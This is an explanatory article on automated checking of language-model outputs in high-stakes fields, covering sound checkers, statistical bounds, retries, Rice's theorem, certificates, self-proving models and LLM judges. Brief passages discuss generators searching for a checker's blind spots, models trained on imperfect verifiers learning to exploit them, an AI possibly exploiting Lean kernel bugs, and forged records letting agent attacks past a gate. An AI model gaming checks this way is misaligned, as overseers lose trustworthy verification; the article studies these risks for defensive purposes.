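# Automated verification of language-model outputs in high-stakes fields: what can be guaranteed

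## What it means to check an AI answer, and what a guarantee promises

A language model is a program that produces text, such as a legal brief, a discharge letter, a mathematical proof or the code that runs a pump. Some of that text is wrong, and the errors often read as smoothly as the rest. In fields where an error can lead to a death, a lawsuit or a large financial loss, someone has to check the output before anyone acts on it. Automated verification gives some or all of that checking to a second program. The idea is older than language models. Engineers have long used formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets a stated requirement, and much of the vocabulary below comes from that field.

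A generator, here a language model, produces an output. A specification states exactly what a correct output must satisfy. A checker (or verifier) tests the output against only that specification, then accepts it, rejects it or declines to judge it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that drafts damage reports on medical devices and checks the dates and identifiers in each draft against the source material. If the source gives a date as 2024-11-03 and the draft has 03.11.2024, the checker accepts it as the same day in another format. It flags any identifier that no longer matches the source. The specification for these items is that the value must equal the value in the source. Nobody can write such a specification for a sentence of free prose, so there the system uses a similarity score, which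 only suggests whether the source supports the sentence.

An approval shows only that an answer meets the specification, which may require less than readers assume. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) gives an example from algebra in which the full answer was two values, 0 and 2. The model proposed only 2, and the checker approved the answer after substituting 2 into the problem and finding that it worked. The approval was correct under the specification, which required every proposed value to work but did not require the list to be complete. When the specification was changed to "the proposed set equals the solution set", the same answer failed. Yin also points out that in traditional program verification, a person wrote the specification and everyone took it as given. With language models, the model under test may also write the specification, so both the answer and the specification can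 contain its errors.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

The scheme is useful mainly because checking an answer often takes far less work than producing it. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to fill in but takes seconds to check. The general question, known as P versus NP, is whether a computer that can quickly check solutions to a problem can also quickly find them. Most computer scientists believe that for some problems it cannot, though the question was still open in late November 2026.

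That same month Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced by Anthropic's models, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of code, too long for anyone to read in a reasonable time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that an independently written checking program went through the full exported proof in just under 28 minutes. Finding a proof takes an open-ended search, but the checker only has to confirm one small step after another. A proof is one kind of certificate, extra material that makes an answer easy to check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a research agenda for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, points out that people therefore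 need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long, and not a proof or the system that found it.

Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares a question with many right answers to a large dartboard. The board gets easier to hit as it grows, but defining its exact edge can remain hard. Similarly, a model asked for a sensible summary of a patient's history needs to produce only one of many acceptable summaries, but the checker has to judge whether any summary it receives is acceptable.

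### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates its specification, and complete if it accepts every output that satisfies it. Neither property is much use alone, because a program can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. In high-stakes work, soundness usually matters more, because rejecting a correct answer tends to cause delay, while accepting a wrong one can do much more harm.

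A false approval is a wrong output that the checker accepts. A checker abstains when it gives no verdict, and the case then usually goes to a person. Abstaining reduces completeness but never soundness, so a designer can improve soundness by making the checker abstain more often, until people are again checking every output.

Soundness is relative to the specification, so even a sound checker gives false approvals if the specification misses what the user wanted. Anyone who relies on an approval is therefore relying on the whole trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold, including the checker, the specification and the hardware. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* cites attackers who broke into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

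Many methods for sound checking come from logic. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. To test whether a claim follows from a set of rules, software gives the solver the rules and the claim's negation. If these cannot all hold, the claim follows. For some kinds of arithmetic, no procedure can settle every case, so there the solver may not reach an answer.

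A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program in which people or models write formal proofs, which it checks mechanically. A small part of it, the kernel, decides whether to accept a proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the tools that help write proofs can be arbitrarily complex without needing to be trusted, because the kernel still checks whatever they produce.

Solvers and proof assistants need input in formal logic, but most users write in English. Autoformalisation uses a language model to translate ordinary language into formal logic. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, calls this step crucial for applying such tools to problems stated in words. But if the translation becomes the specification, the trusted base includes a language model's output.

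### What a guarantee can promise

People use the word "verified" for guarantees of very different strength. The strongest is a logical proof that an output meets a specification. It covers every case the specification describes, including cases nobody has met yet, without sampling. The guarantee does not hold if the specification differs from what the user meant, or if another part of the trusted base fails.

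Lean can confirm that a formal statement is well formed and check a proof of it, but it cannot check whether the statement matches what the user meant. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations compile without being faithful. For an AI agent that translated mathematical statements into Lean, the share that compiled exceeded the share judged faithful by 29.5 percentage points, and human reviewers confirmed 23.8 of those points as real translation errors. Newer models do much better. A judge model accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and the same share of those by Claude Opus 5.5, and a further review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors. AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5, carried out that review, though the researchers had validated the procedure against human labels. Methods for confirming that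 a given translation is faithful remain imperfect, and *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) warned that no automated system could confirm this with high certainty.

A statistical bound makes a weaker promise, about a population of cases: with a stated confidence, the error rate over that population stays below a stated figure. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 wrong answers at random from all the wrong answers a model gives in some job, and the checker approves 50 of them, or 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook result, then lets the auditor say with 95% confidence that the checker approves at most

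5% + √(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 8.9%

of the wrong answers in the whole population. Conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold on past cases, yields promises of this general type. They concern the run of cases and not the particular answer on somebody's desk. They can also be true and useless. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a bound on the loss from a method for dividing computing effort between producing answers and checking them, then reports that with 70 tasks for calibration and 70 for evaluation its sampling margin alone comes to 60 percentage points. The loss actually observed was under one point.

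A statistical bound assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, and switching to a new generator is enough to violate that assumption. Iyengar used a fixed set of tests for short programs and measured what share of each model's wrong programs passed. The share was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but across all 17 models compared, the share rose almost in step with ability.

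*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that, among programs that passed the same kind of tests, a larger share were wrong when weaker models wrote them. This earlier finding seems to contradict the result above, but the two use different measures. A strong model writes few wrong programs, so even if a third of them pass, they make up a small part of what the tests approve. Anyone quoting a "false positive rate" for a checker should say whether it is the share of wrong answers that pass or the share of passing answers that are wrong.

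Some results are only error rates measured on a test set, with no bound attached. Sigloch and Benzmüller report that HAIMEDA detected over 83% of false structured entries and 72% of fabrications in free text. These figures describe performance on the test, and using them to predict future performance assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. They also include no margin for sampling error. They stop being informative if the designers picked convenient cases or if the work changes after the test. Comparing two dates is deterministic, yet the system still missed errors in structured entries. This can happen, for example, when the system extracts the entries from the text, before it compares anything.

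### What retrying does to an error rate

So far, we have considered checking a single answer from the model. Another common approach is to have the model generate many answers and keep one that passes the check.

Suppose a checker approves 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If it checks 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong, it will approve about 855 of the 950 right answers and about 2.5 of the wrong ones. Roughly 0.3% of the approved answers will be wrong, compared with 5% before the check. Whether that is low enough depends on the field.

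Now suppose that the generator cannot find the right answer to those 50 questions, and that after every rejection it submits another wrong one, up to 20 attempts in all. If the verdicts are independent, the checker stops all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. At least one wrong answer gets through with probability

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

About 32 of the 50 questions now end in a false approval, up from 2.5. Retries also let nearly all 950 right answers pass, but the share of wrong answers among the approved ones rises from 0.3% to about 3.3%. Without a limit on attempts, the checker would eventually approve wrong answers to all 50 questions, and the error rate would return to 5%, the same as with no checker.

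Iyengar gives a formula for the more general case in which each attempt has some chance p of being right. Let τ be the share of right answers that the checker accepts and f the share of wrong ones. The chance that any one attempt passes is s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system hands in one of the approved answers at random, the probability that it hands in a right answer after N independent attempts is

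(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows. The first stays fixed and sets a ceiling equal to the share of approved answers that are right. With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the ceiling is 99.7% for a question that the generator gets right 95% of the time. For a question that it gets right 1% of the time, the ceiling is 15%, so 85% of approved answers are wrong. A checker that performs respectably on average can therefore be nearly worthless on hard questions, which are also retried the most.

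Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to false approvals and looked for the best number of attempts. It was often below 10, even when they treated computing time as free. When the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded the benefit of a right one, the best number could be zero.

The 64% figure assumes that verdicts are independent, but real ones are not. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight AI judges. This correlation can make blind retrying less effective than the calculation suggests, since 20 wrong answers with the same flaw may all be rejected. But it helps a generator that searches for the checker's blind spots, because it can keep using any it finds. Training can act as this kind of search, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on an imperfect checker's verdicts may learn to exploit its weaknesses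 instead of solving the task. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

A robustness guarantee is a promise about the checker's errors that still holds when the inputs change, or when someone selects or trains the generator to pass the check. Even a low average error rate does not provide this guarantee, because it describes past wrong answers, and a generator that optimises against the check will produce different ones. Soundness still holds under these conditions. If the 5% in the calculation above is replaced with 0%, the chance of a false approval stays zero for any number of attempts.

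That leaves the trusted base as the place to attack. The Lean manual therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends extra checks for them. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls kernel bugs that once allowed proofs of 0 = 1 and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws. But Aaronson also notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had so far needed a retraction. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the newer Lean checkers, reported in December that he had yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

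## Why no checker works for every output, and when an answer can carry its own proof

No checker can be sound and complete for every kind of output, for two unrelated reasons. Computability theory shows that no program can correctly judge the behaviour of every other program. And many claims about the world have no exact specification to check them against, however powerful the checker.

### Rice's theorem

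Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program behaves in some specified way. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or no programs have. Behaviour here means what a program does when it runs, such as returning the right dose. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, and these are often easy to check.

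The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish running on a given input. Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself finish, then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

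Suppose someone now offers a checker that can tell whether any program computes squares, returning 9 for 3, 16 for 4 and so on. To find out whether some program A finishes on an input i, we write a new program T that takes a number n and does the following:

1. Run A on i and ignore the result.
2. Return n².

If A finishes on i, T goes on to step 2 and computes squares. Otherwise, T runs forever and returns nothing. A checker that could always tell whether T computes squares would therefore solve the halting problem. No program can do that for every A and i, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument works for other behaviour, such as computing a payroll or controlling a pump.

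Rice's theorem applies directly when a language model writes code. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guards, programs that decide which of a model's outputs to let through. If the policy defining permitted outputs is undecidable and the model can produce any text, no guard can let through exactly the permitted outputs.

### What the theorem leaves open

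A checker can avoid the limit in Rice's theorem by abstaining. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato define a program verifier as something that answers either "true" or "don't know". They prove that a sound verifier of program behaviour cannot also be complete unless the properties it checks are trivial. A sound verifier can still prove many true properties and abstain on the rest.

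Under the assumptions of *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. If a guard blocked only finitely many, adding them to a list of exceptions would make it exact, which the theorem rules out. The blocked outputs could be ones that nobody would ever want or the ones that users need most, and the theorem gives no way of telling which.

Another approach is to restrict the programs. No method can decide in general whether a program will finish, but running it for a million steps shows whether it finishes within that limit. Some programming languages have type systems that reject any program in which certain errors could occur, along with some harmless programs. Limiting the length of outputs also makes an exact guard possible in principle, since a finite table could list the verdict on each one. For outputs of 1,000 tokens (the word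 fragments that models produce) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would need 10^5,000 entries, so this approach has little practical value.

The theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every program, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct. Public discussion has sometimes missed this distinction. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), criticises popular summaries of a paper that used an argument like Rice's. The summaries said the paper had shown that complex AI systems can't be designed without unintended consequences. If that were right, formal verification would be hopeless too, yet engineers use it routinely. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes both points about AI models: no procedure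 can decide whether an arbitrary model's outputs satisfy a non-trivial condition, but developers can build models that provably satisfy it from parts already proved to do so.

A checker can also do more with a hint. To prove something about a program with a loop, one usually needs an invariant, a condition that stays true each time the loop repeats. Finding a suitable invariant can be hard, but checking a proposed one is often much easier. Cousot and colleagues prove that when there are infinitely many possible conditions, no general method can turn a program that checks them into an equally powerful program that finds them. Since the generator has to search for the answer anyway, it makes sense to have it supply the hint as well.

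### Claims about the open world

Rice's theorem concerns precisely stated questions that no program can always answer. The claim "this patient has appendicitis" is a different problem, because its truth depends on the patient's body, and no formal condition on the text of a medical record is equivalent to it. Neither a restricted programming language nor a faster computer would help. Yin argues that a checker can at most compare such claims with evidence.

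A checker can still be complete for a formal rule that stands in for the claim. The Alvarado score estimates the risk of appendicitis from eight findings, and software can compute it exactly. Yin built a version that returns a range when findings are missing. For one fictional patient the range was 3 to 8, too wide to support a diagnosis. For another it was 7 to 9, which meant high risk whatever the missing neutrophil count was. The software can guarantee that it applied the rule correctly to the recorded findings, but not that the findings are right or that the patient has appendicitis.

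Some questions have no correct answer that everyone would accept. Suppose two doctors read the same summary of a patient's history, and one finds it adequate while the other wants more detail. A deterministic checker has to return the same verdict for both, so it will disagree with one of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate when the acceptable outputs depend on the evaluator in a way that the input does not reveal. A checker can still handle a question with many acceptable outputs by accepting them all. A hospital could avoid the difficulty by specifying what every summary must contain, but the checker would then enforce the hospital's standard and not each doctor's judgement.

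### Why confirming answers does not show that none was missed

Even with a precise specification, it is easy to check the wrong thing. Let C be the set of answers that a model proposes, and P(x) the statement that x is a correct answer. Substituting each proposed answer into the problem establishes that

for every c in C, P(c) is true.

A user who asked for all the answers also needs to know that

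for every x, if P(x) is true, then x is in C.

Correctness and completeness do not imply each other. A list of a patient's dangerous drug interactions can be correct in every entry and still omit the one that matters. A checker that checks only the listed entries will miss this omission, however accurate it is.

Testing more cases helps only if they include the one that exposes the error. Yin tried a checker that sampled possible values in 20 mathematics problems. It gave three false approvals, and in each the sample had missed the value or gap that mattered. The same difficulty arises in security. Yin describes a gate that blocked every unauthorised action an AI agent attempted in tests, as long as the platform's records were intact. When 10% of the confirmation records were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

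Proving that a list of solutions is complete takes an argument that covers every possibility. To show that 0 and 2 are the only solutions of x² = 2x, we rewrite the equation as x(x − 2) = 0. A product of two numbers is zero only if one of them is zero, so x must be 0 or 2. The factorisation is a certificate that the list is complete, and checking it requires no search.

### A worked certificate

The greatest common divisor (gcd) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Suppose a model gives 18 as the gcd of 252 and 198, and adds the equation

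18 = 4 · 252 − 5 · 198.

The number 18 divides both 252 and 198, since 252 = 14 · 18 and 198 = 11 · 18. Any number that divides both also divides 4 · 252 − 5 · 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. We have therefore shown that 18 is the greatest common divisor without trying any other candidate.

The multipliers 4 and −5 are called Bézout coefficients. A program can find them with an extended version of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. The checker needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, so it doesn't have to repeat that work. The check works the same way whether the coefficients came from a textbook, a language model or an unreliable source.

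No certificate can make a wrong answer pass the check, so the checker's false-approval rate is exactly zero. If the model claims 36, the check fails because 36 does not divide 198. If it claims 9, the divisions succeed, but the model must also write 9 as a multiple of 252 plus a multiple of 198. This is impossible because every such sum is a multiple of 18.

### Interactive proofs

A certificate is a single message. In an interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, the verifier can also ask questions. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince the much weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier chooses some of its questions at random.

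In a standard classroom example, the verifier is colour-blind and the prover claims that two balls have different colours. The verifier hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but has to guess if the balls are identical, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1/2^20, or about one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince the verifier that the colours differ even though they cannot see the difference. The test works only because the prover does not know in advance whether the verifier will swap the balls.

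A weak verifier can check much more when it can interact with a prover. In the MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) recalls a 1990 theorem that such interaction lets an efficient verifier check the answer to any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. These problems include showing that a large puzzle has no solution, for which nobody has found a general way to write a short certificate.

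For some of these problems, the prover might need an impossible amount of computing time. Researchers have therefore looked for "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the prover's work is manageable too. Such proofs exist for a large class of computations that split well into parallel steps. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes using them for AI safety, as an alternative to having two models argue in front of a judge.

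### Models trained to prove their answers

A language model that usually gives the right answer may still be unable to prove that a particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) set out to train models that can do so. A self-proving model produces an answer and then tries to prove it correct to a fixed verifier that people have written by hand and proved sound.

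The soundness condition is that for every input x, every wrong answer y and every prover P,

Pr[the verifier accepts y as the answer to x after questioning P] ≤ δ.

The number δ is called the soundness error, and the probability comes from random choices made during the conversation. The condition covers every prover, even one with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code, so training a model to fool the verifier cannot break this robustness guarantee. Retrying helps a prover little when δ is small. If δ is one in a million and the verifier makes fresh random choices each time, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 wrong answers is at most 20 in a million, compared with 64% for the earlier checker that approved 5% of wrong answers.

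The guarantee for the model is only average-case. Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the share of inputs, drawn from some population, on which it gives an answer and convinces the verifier. A model that is nearly always right can still have low verifiability, because it may fail to produce valid proofs. The user then loses a correct answer but does not receive a wrong one marked as verified.

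The paper gives two main training methods. In Transcript Learning, an honest prover first generates conversations that the verifier accepts, and the model learns to reproduce them. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), the model makes its own attempts and learns from those the verifier accepts. RLVF needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time to have anything to learn from.

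When proofs are hard to find, trainers can sometimes start from the proof and work back to the question. For example, some cryptographic systems need a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring a large number is hard, but trainers can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime, as for instance with 2 · 3 · 7 + 1 = 43. The risk is that the model learns patterns specific to the program that generated the examples and does worse on questions from other sources.

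Amit and colleagues tested their methods on the gcd, using a very small model (6.3 million parameters), numbers up to 10,000 and the verifier described above, for which δ = 0. They evaluated the model on 1,000 pairs of numbers it had not seen in training.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not trained to prove |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
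| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain Transcript Learning, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof on about 38% of the pairs. Including some steps of Euclid's algorithm in the training examples cut this to under 3%. The models also proved answers that needed more steps than the examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy the steps. RLVF took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for Transcript Learning.

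Ordinary software computes a gcd instantly, so this model isn't needed in practice, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to supply certificates for at least one simple task. Each new task needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model. The paper also proves that Transcript Learning converges, but the proof assumes concavity, which does not hold for neural networks in general.

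Training on a verifier's verdicts has since become common. Paradise traces its spread from the language model Tülu 3 in November 2024 to medical reasoning and robotics, but adds that the verifiers "have rarely been provably sound". Without a proven δ, a model trained this way may get better at its task, but its users have no guarantee about any particular answer. Paradise is now working on sound verifiers based on Lean, and asks whether one model could learn to satisfy a whole class of verifiers.

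Other researchers have replaced the hand-written verifier with a language model or a person. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language-model verifier can reject valid arguments or accept flawed ones when the subject is near the limit of its competence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies human reviewers, who also make mistakes. The classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, so its bound on false approvals does not carry over to these systems, even if the conversation looks the same.

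### Which high-stakes questions have certificates

Certificates are available for many questions about mathematics, software and planning. A formal proof can certify a theorem or show that a program meets its specification. *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive proofs to a model checker, a tool for examining every state a finite system can reach. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies related methods to claims about how well a model did in an evaluation.

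Certificates can also show that a plan is the best possible. Suppose a clinic has 60 nurse-hours and 60 doctor-hours a week. Some patients need one hour with a nurse and three with a doctor, and the rest need the reverse. A model outputs a schedule with 15 patients of each kind, along with the claim that no schedule can fit more than 30 patients. Every patient uses four staff-hours and the clinic has 120, so the claim is right. Linear programming, a standard method for allocating resources, can supply a similar argument for any optimal plan if fractional quantities are allowed.

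The clinic's certificate depends on the figure of four hours per patient, which no calculation can confirm. Most certificates used outside mathematics have the same limitation. A checker can confirm that a dose follows from a patient's recorded weight, but the scales may have been wrong. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) distinguishes proofs of correctness from proofs of other properties. Cryptography can help to show where an answer came from, but proof that a particular model produced a diagnosis is no evidence that the diagnosis is right.

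No certificate of this kind exists to show whether a patient will respond to a treatment, whether a summary leaves out something important, or whether a court will find an argument persuasive. A model can give evidence for such claims. A checker can confirm that the evidence exists and that any calculations are correct, but a person or another system still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

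## Language models as general-purpose judges

Developers often use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether evidence is good enough. A judge can take any output in any field because its specification is an instruction in ordinary language, such as "decide whether this proof is correct". Developers don't have to translate the instruction into logic, but nobody can prove that the judge applies it correctly.

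### How judging works

The simplest judge gives a direct verdict. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in this role. Each model was given Olympiad-level problems with proofs that other models had written, and was asked to judge each proof "correct" or "incorrect" with an explanation.

A rubric divides the verdict into smaller questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on Colombian law and used a rubric to grade the answers to 350 of the questions. The judge first split an expert's reference answer into separate ideas and flagged the core ones. For each model's answer, it then recorded which ideas the answer covered or contradicted, labelled every cited legal provision as correct, wrong or non-existent, and gave a score from 1 to 5.

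Several judges can also vote or pool their marks. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built from German public law exams, three models from different developers mark each essay against a reference solution. The essay receives the median mark, so one unusually low or high mark has little effect.

A judge can also work with retrieved sources or tools. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three judges with and without the source text. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of a judge's flags that are right with the share of real cases it flags, and is 1 for a perfect judge. The judges scored about 0.2 without the source and between 0.34 and 0.48 with it, which is much better but still poor. When a judge uses tools, a model still makes the final decision. For example, Yin describes FACTOOL, a fact-checker that gathers evidence with search engines and a code interpreter, then uses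 a language model to decide what the evidence shows.

### The case for judges

Expert checking is slow. Annotators for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) spent over 500 hours marking 200 mathematical solutions step by step, an average of more than two and a half hours each. The Colombian study produced 11,055 free-text answers, far more than its legal experts could have marked. Automated judges scored all of them, and their ranking of the models closely matched the ranking from the experts' blind marks on a sample.

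Judges have also improved quickly. Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On whole solutions, GPT-4.1 scored 58.9%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months later, scored 89.7%. Cheaper models can catch up when verdicts from several runs are combined. Naik and colleagues ran one small model, Qwen3.5-35B, 12 times on each proof with eight different sets of instructions, and accepted a proof if at least eight runs approved it. On one dataset, this raised balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

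Experts also disagree with one another. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting facts from records. Scores for diagnosis and safety were lower, at 0.47 to 0.71, but agreement among physicians was only 0.57 to 0.73. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and its choice matched the majority of five experts on eight. Its choices matched those of individual experts more often than the experts' choices matched each other, although ten pairs is a small sample.

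Perhaps the best evidence for using language models as judges comes from FrontierMath, a set of 350 very hard problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review by the research group Epoch AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch revised 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the set. AI review is especially useful for flagging errors because a person can check a specific error that the judge names, whereas an approval leaves the person unable to tell whether the answer has no errors or the judge missed them.

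### Answers that need an expert

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judge models miss errors in university mathematics. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems. Forty-eight experts marked the proofs, with two experts on each problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. Seven judge models then marked the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows only minor gaps in the explanation.

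| Marker | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | (reference) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of the proofs, only slightly more than the experts did, yet it approved 38% of the flawed ones. Flawed proofs made up 32.3% of the total, so about one in six of the proofs it approved was flawed (0.323 × 0.380 / 0.741 ≈ 0.17). A model's pass rate can be close to the experts' even when it approves many flawed proofs, because the sound proofs it wrongly rejects partly offset them.

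Changing the instructions has had mixed results. A stricter rubric left GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.69. Naik and colleagues' strict step-by-step prompt nearly eliminated false approvals for most models. But the models also rejected many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

Some failures look odd to a human marker. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes judges that identified a student's key error and still gave too many marks. Naik and colleagues saw judges fill a gap in a proof with their own argument, then accept the proof as if its author had supplied that argument. One of the team's more successful prompts uses this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and reject it if it needs more than a trivial repair.

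Language models show a similar weakness when judging answers to clinical questions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave frontier models the same pairs of answers that medical specialists had compared. The models mostly agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the rest of the ranking. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. The models also generally reported bigger differences between the tools than the specialists did.

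A judge's verdict can also depend on features of an answer unrelated to its correctness, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes.

Newer models would probably approve fewer of the flawed proofs than GPT-5.2 Pro did, but experts would again need to mark a sample to find out how many. Using the judge can reduce the experts' work, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

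### What a vote among judges adds

If three judges each make a mistake 8% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 1.8%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three models of about this accuracy: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each had to pick the better answer in 400 pairs for which the dataset recorded the right choice. The majority was wrong on 6.7% of pairs, nearly four times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent and only slightly below a single judge's error rate. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, about safety, the majority was right 68.0% of the time and the average judge 71%.

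The reason is that the judges tend to fail on the same pairs. On the first dataset the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For three judges and ρ = 0.56, the formula gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even a hundred judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8 independent ones. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error, but doesn't directly predict how often a majority will be right.

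Kohli measured how correlated errors affect majority votes, using nine judges from seven model families. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as the right answer for each pair. Individual judges were right on 64% to 72% of pairs, and the panel's majority vote was right on 72.0%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the panel reached about 94%. Difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

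All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, so unanimity was not a safe signal either. Independent judges would almost never have all been wrong on the same pair.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied why models make the same errors, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when these came from different developers and used different architectures. A model used as a judge is likely to approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

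The Colombian study, which used newer models, found even more overlap. On multiple-choice questions, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which model to believe.

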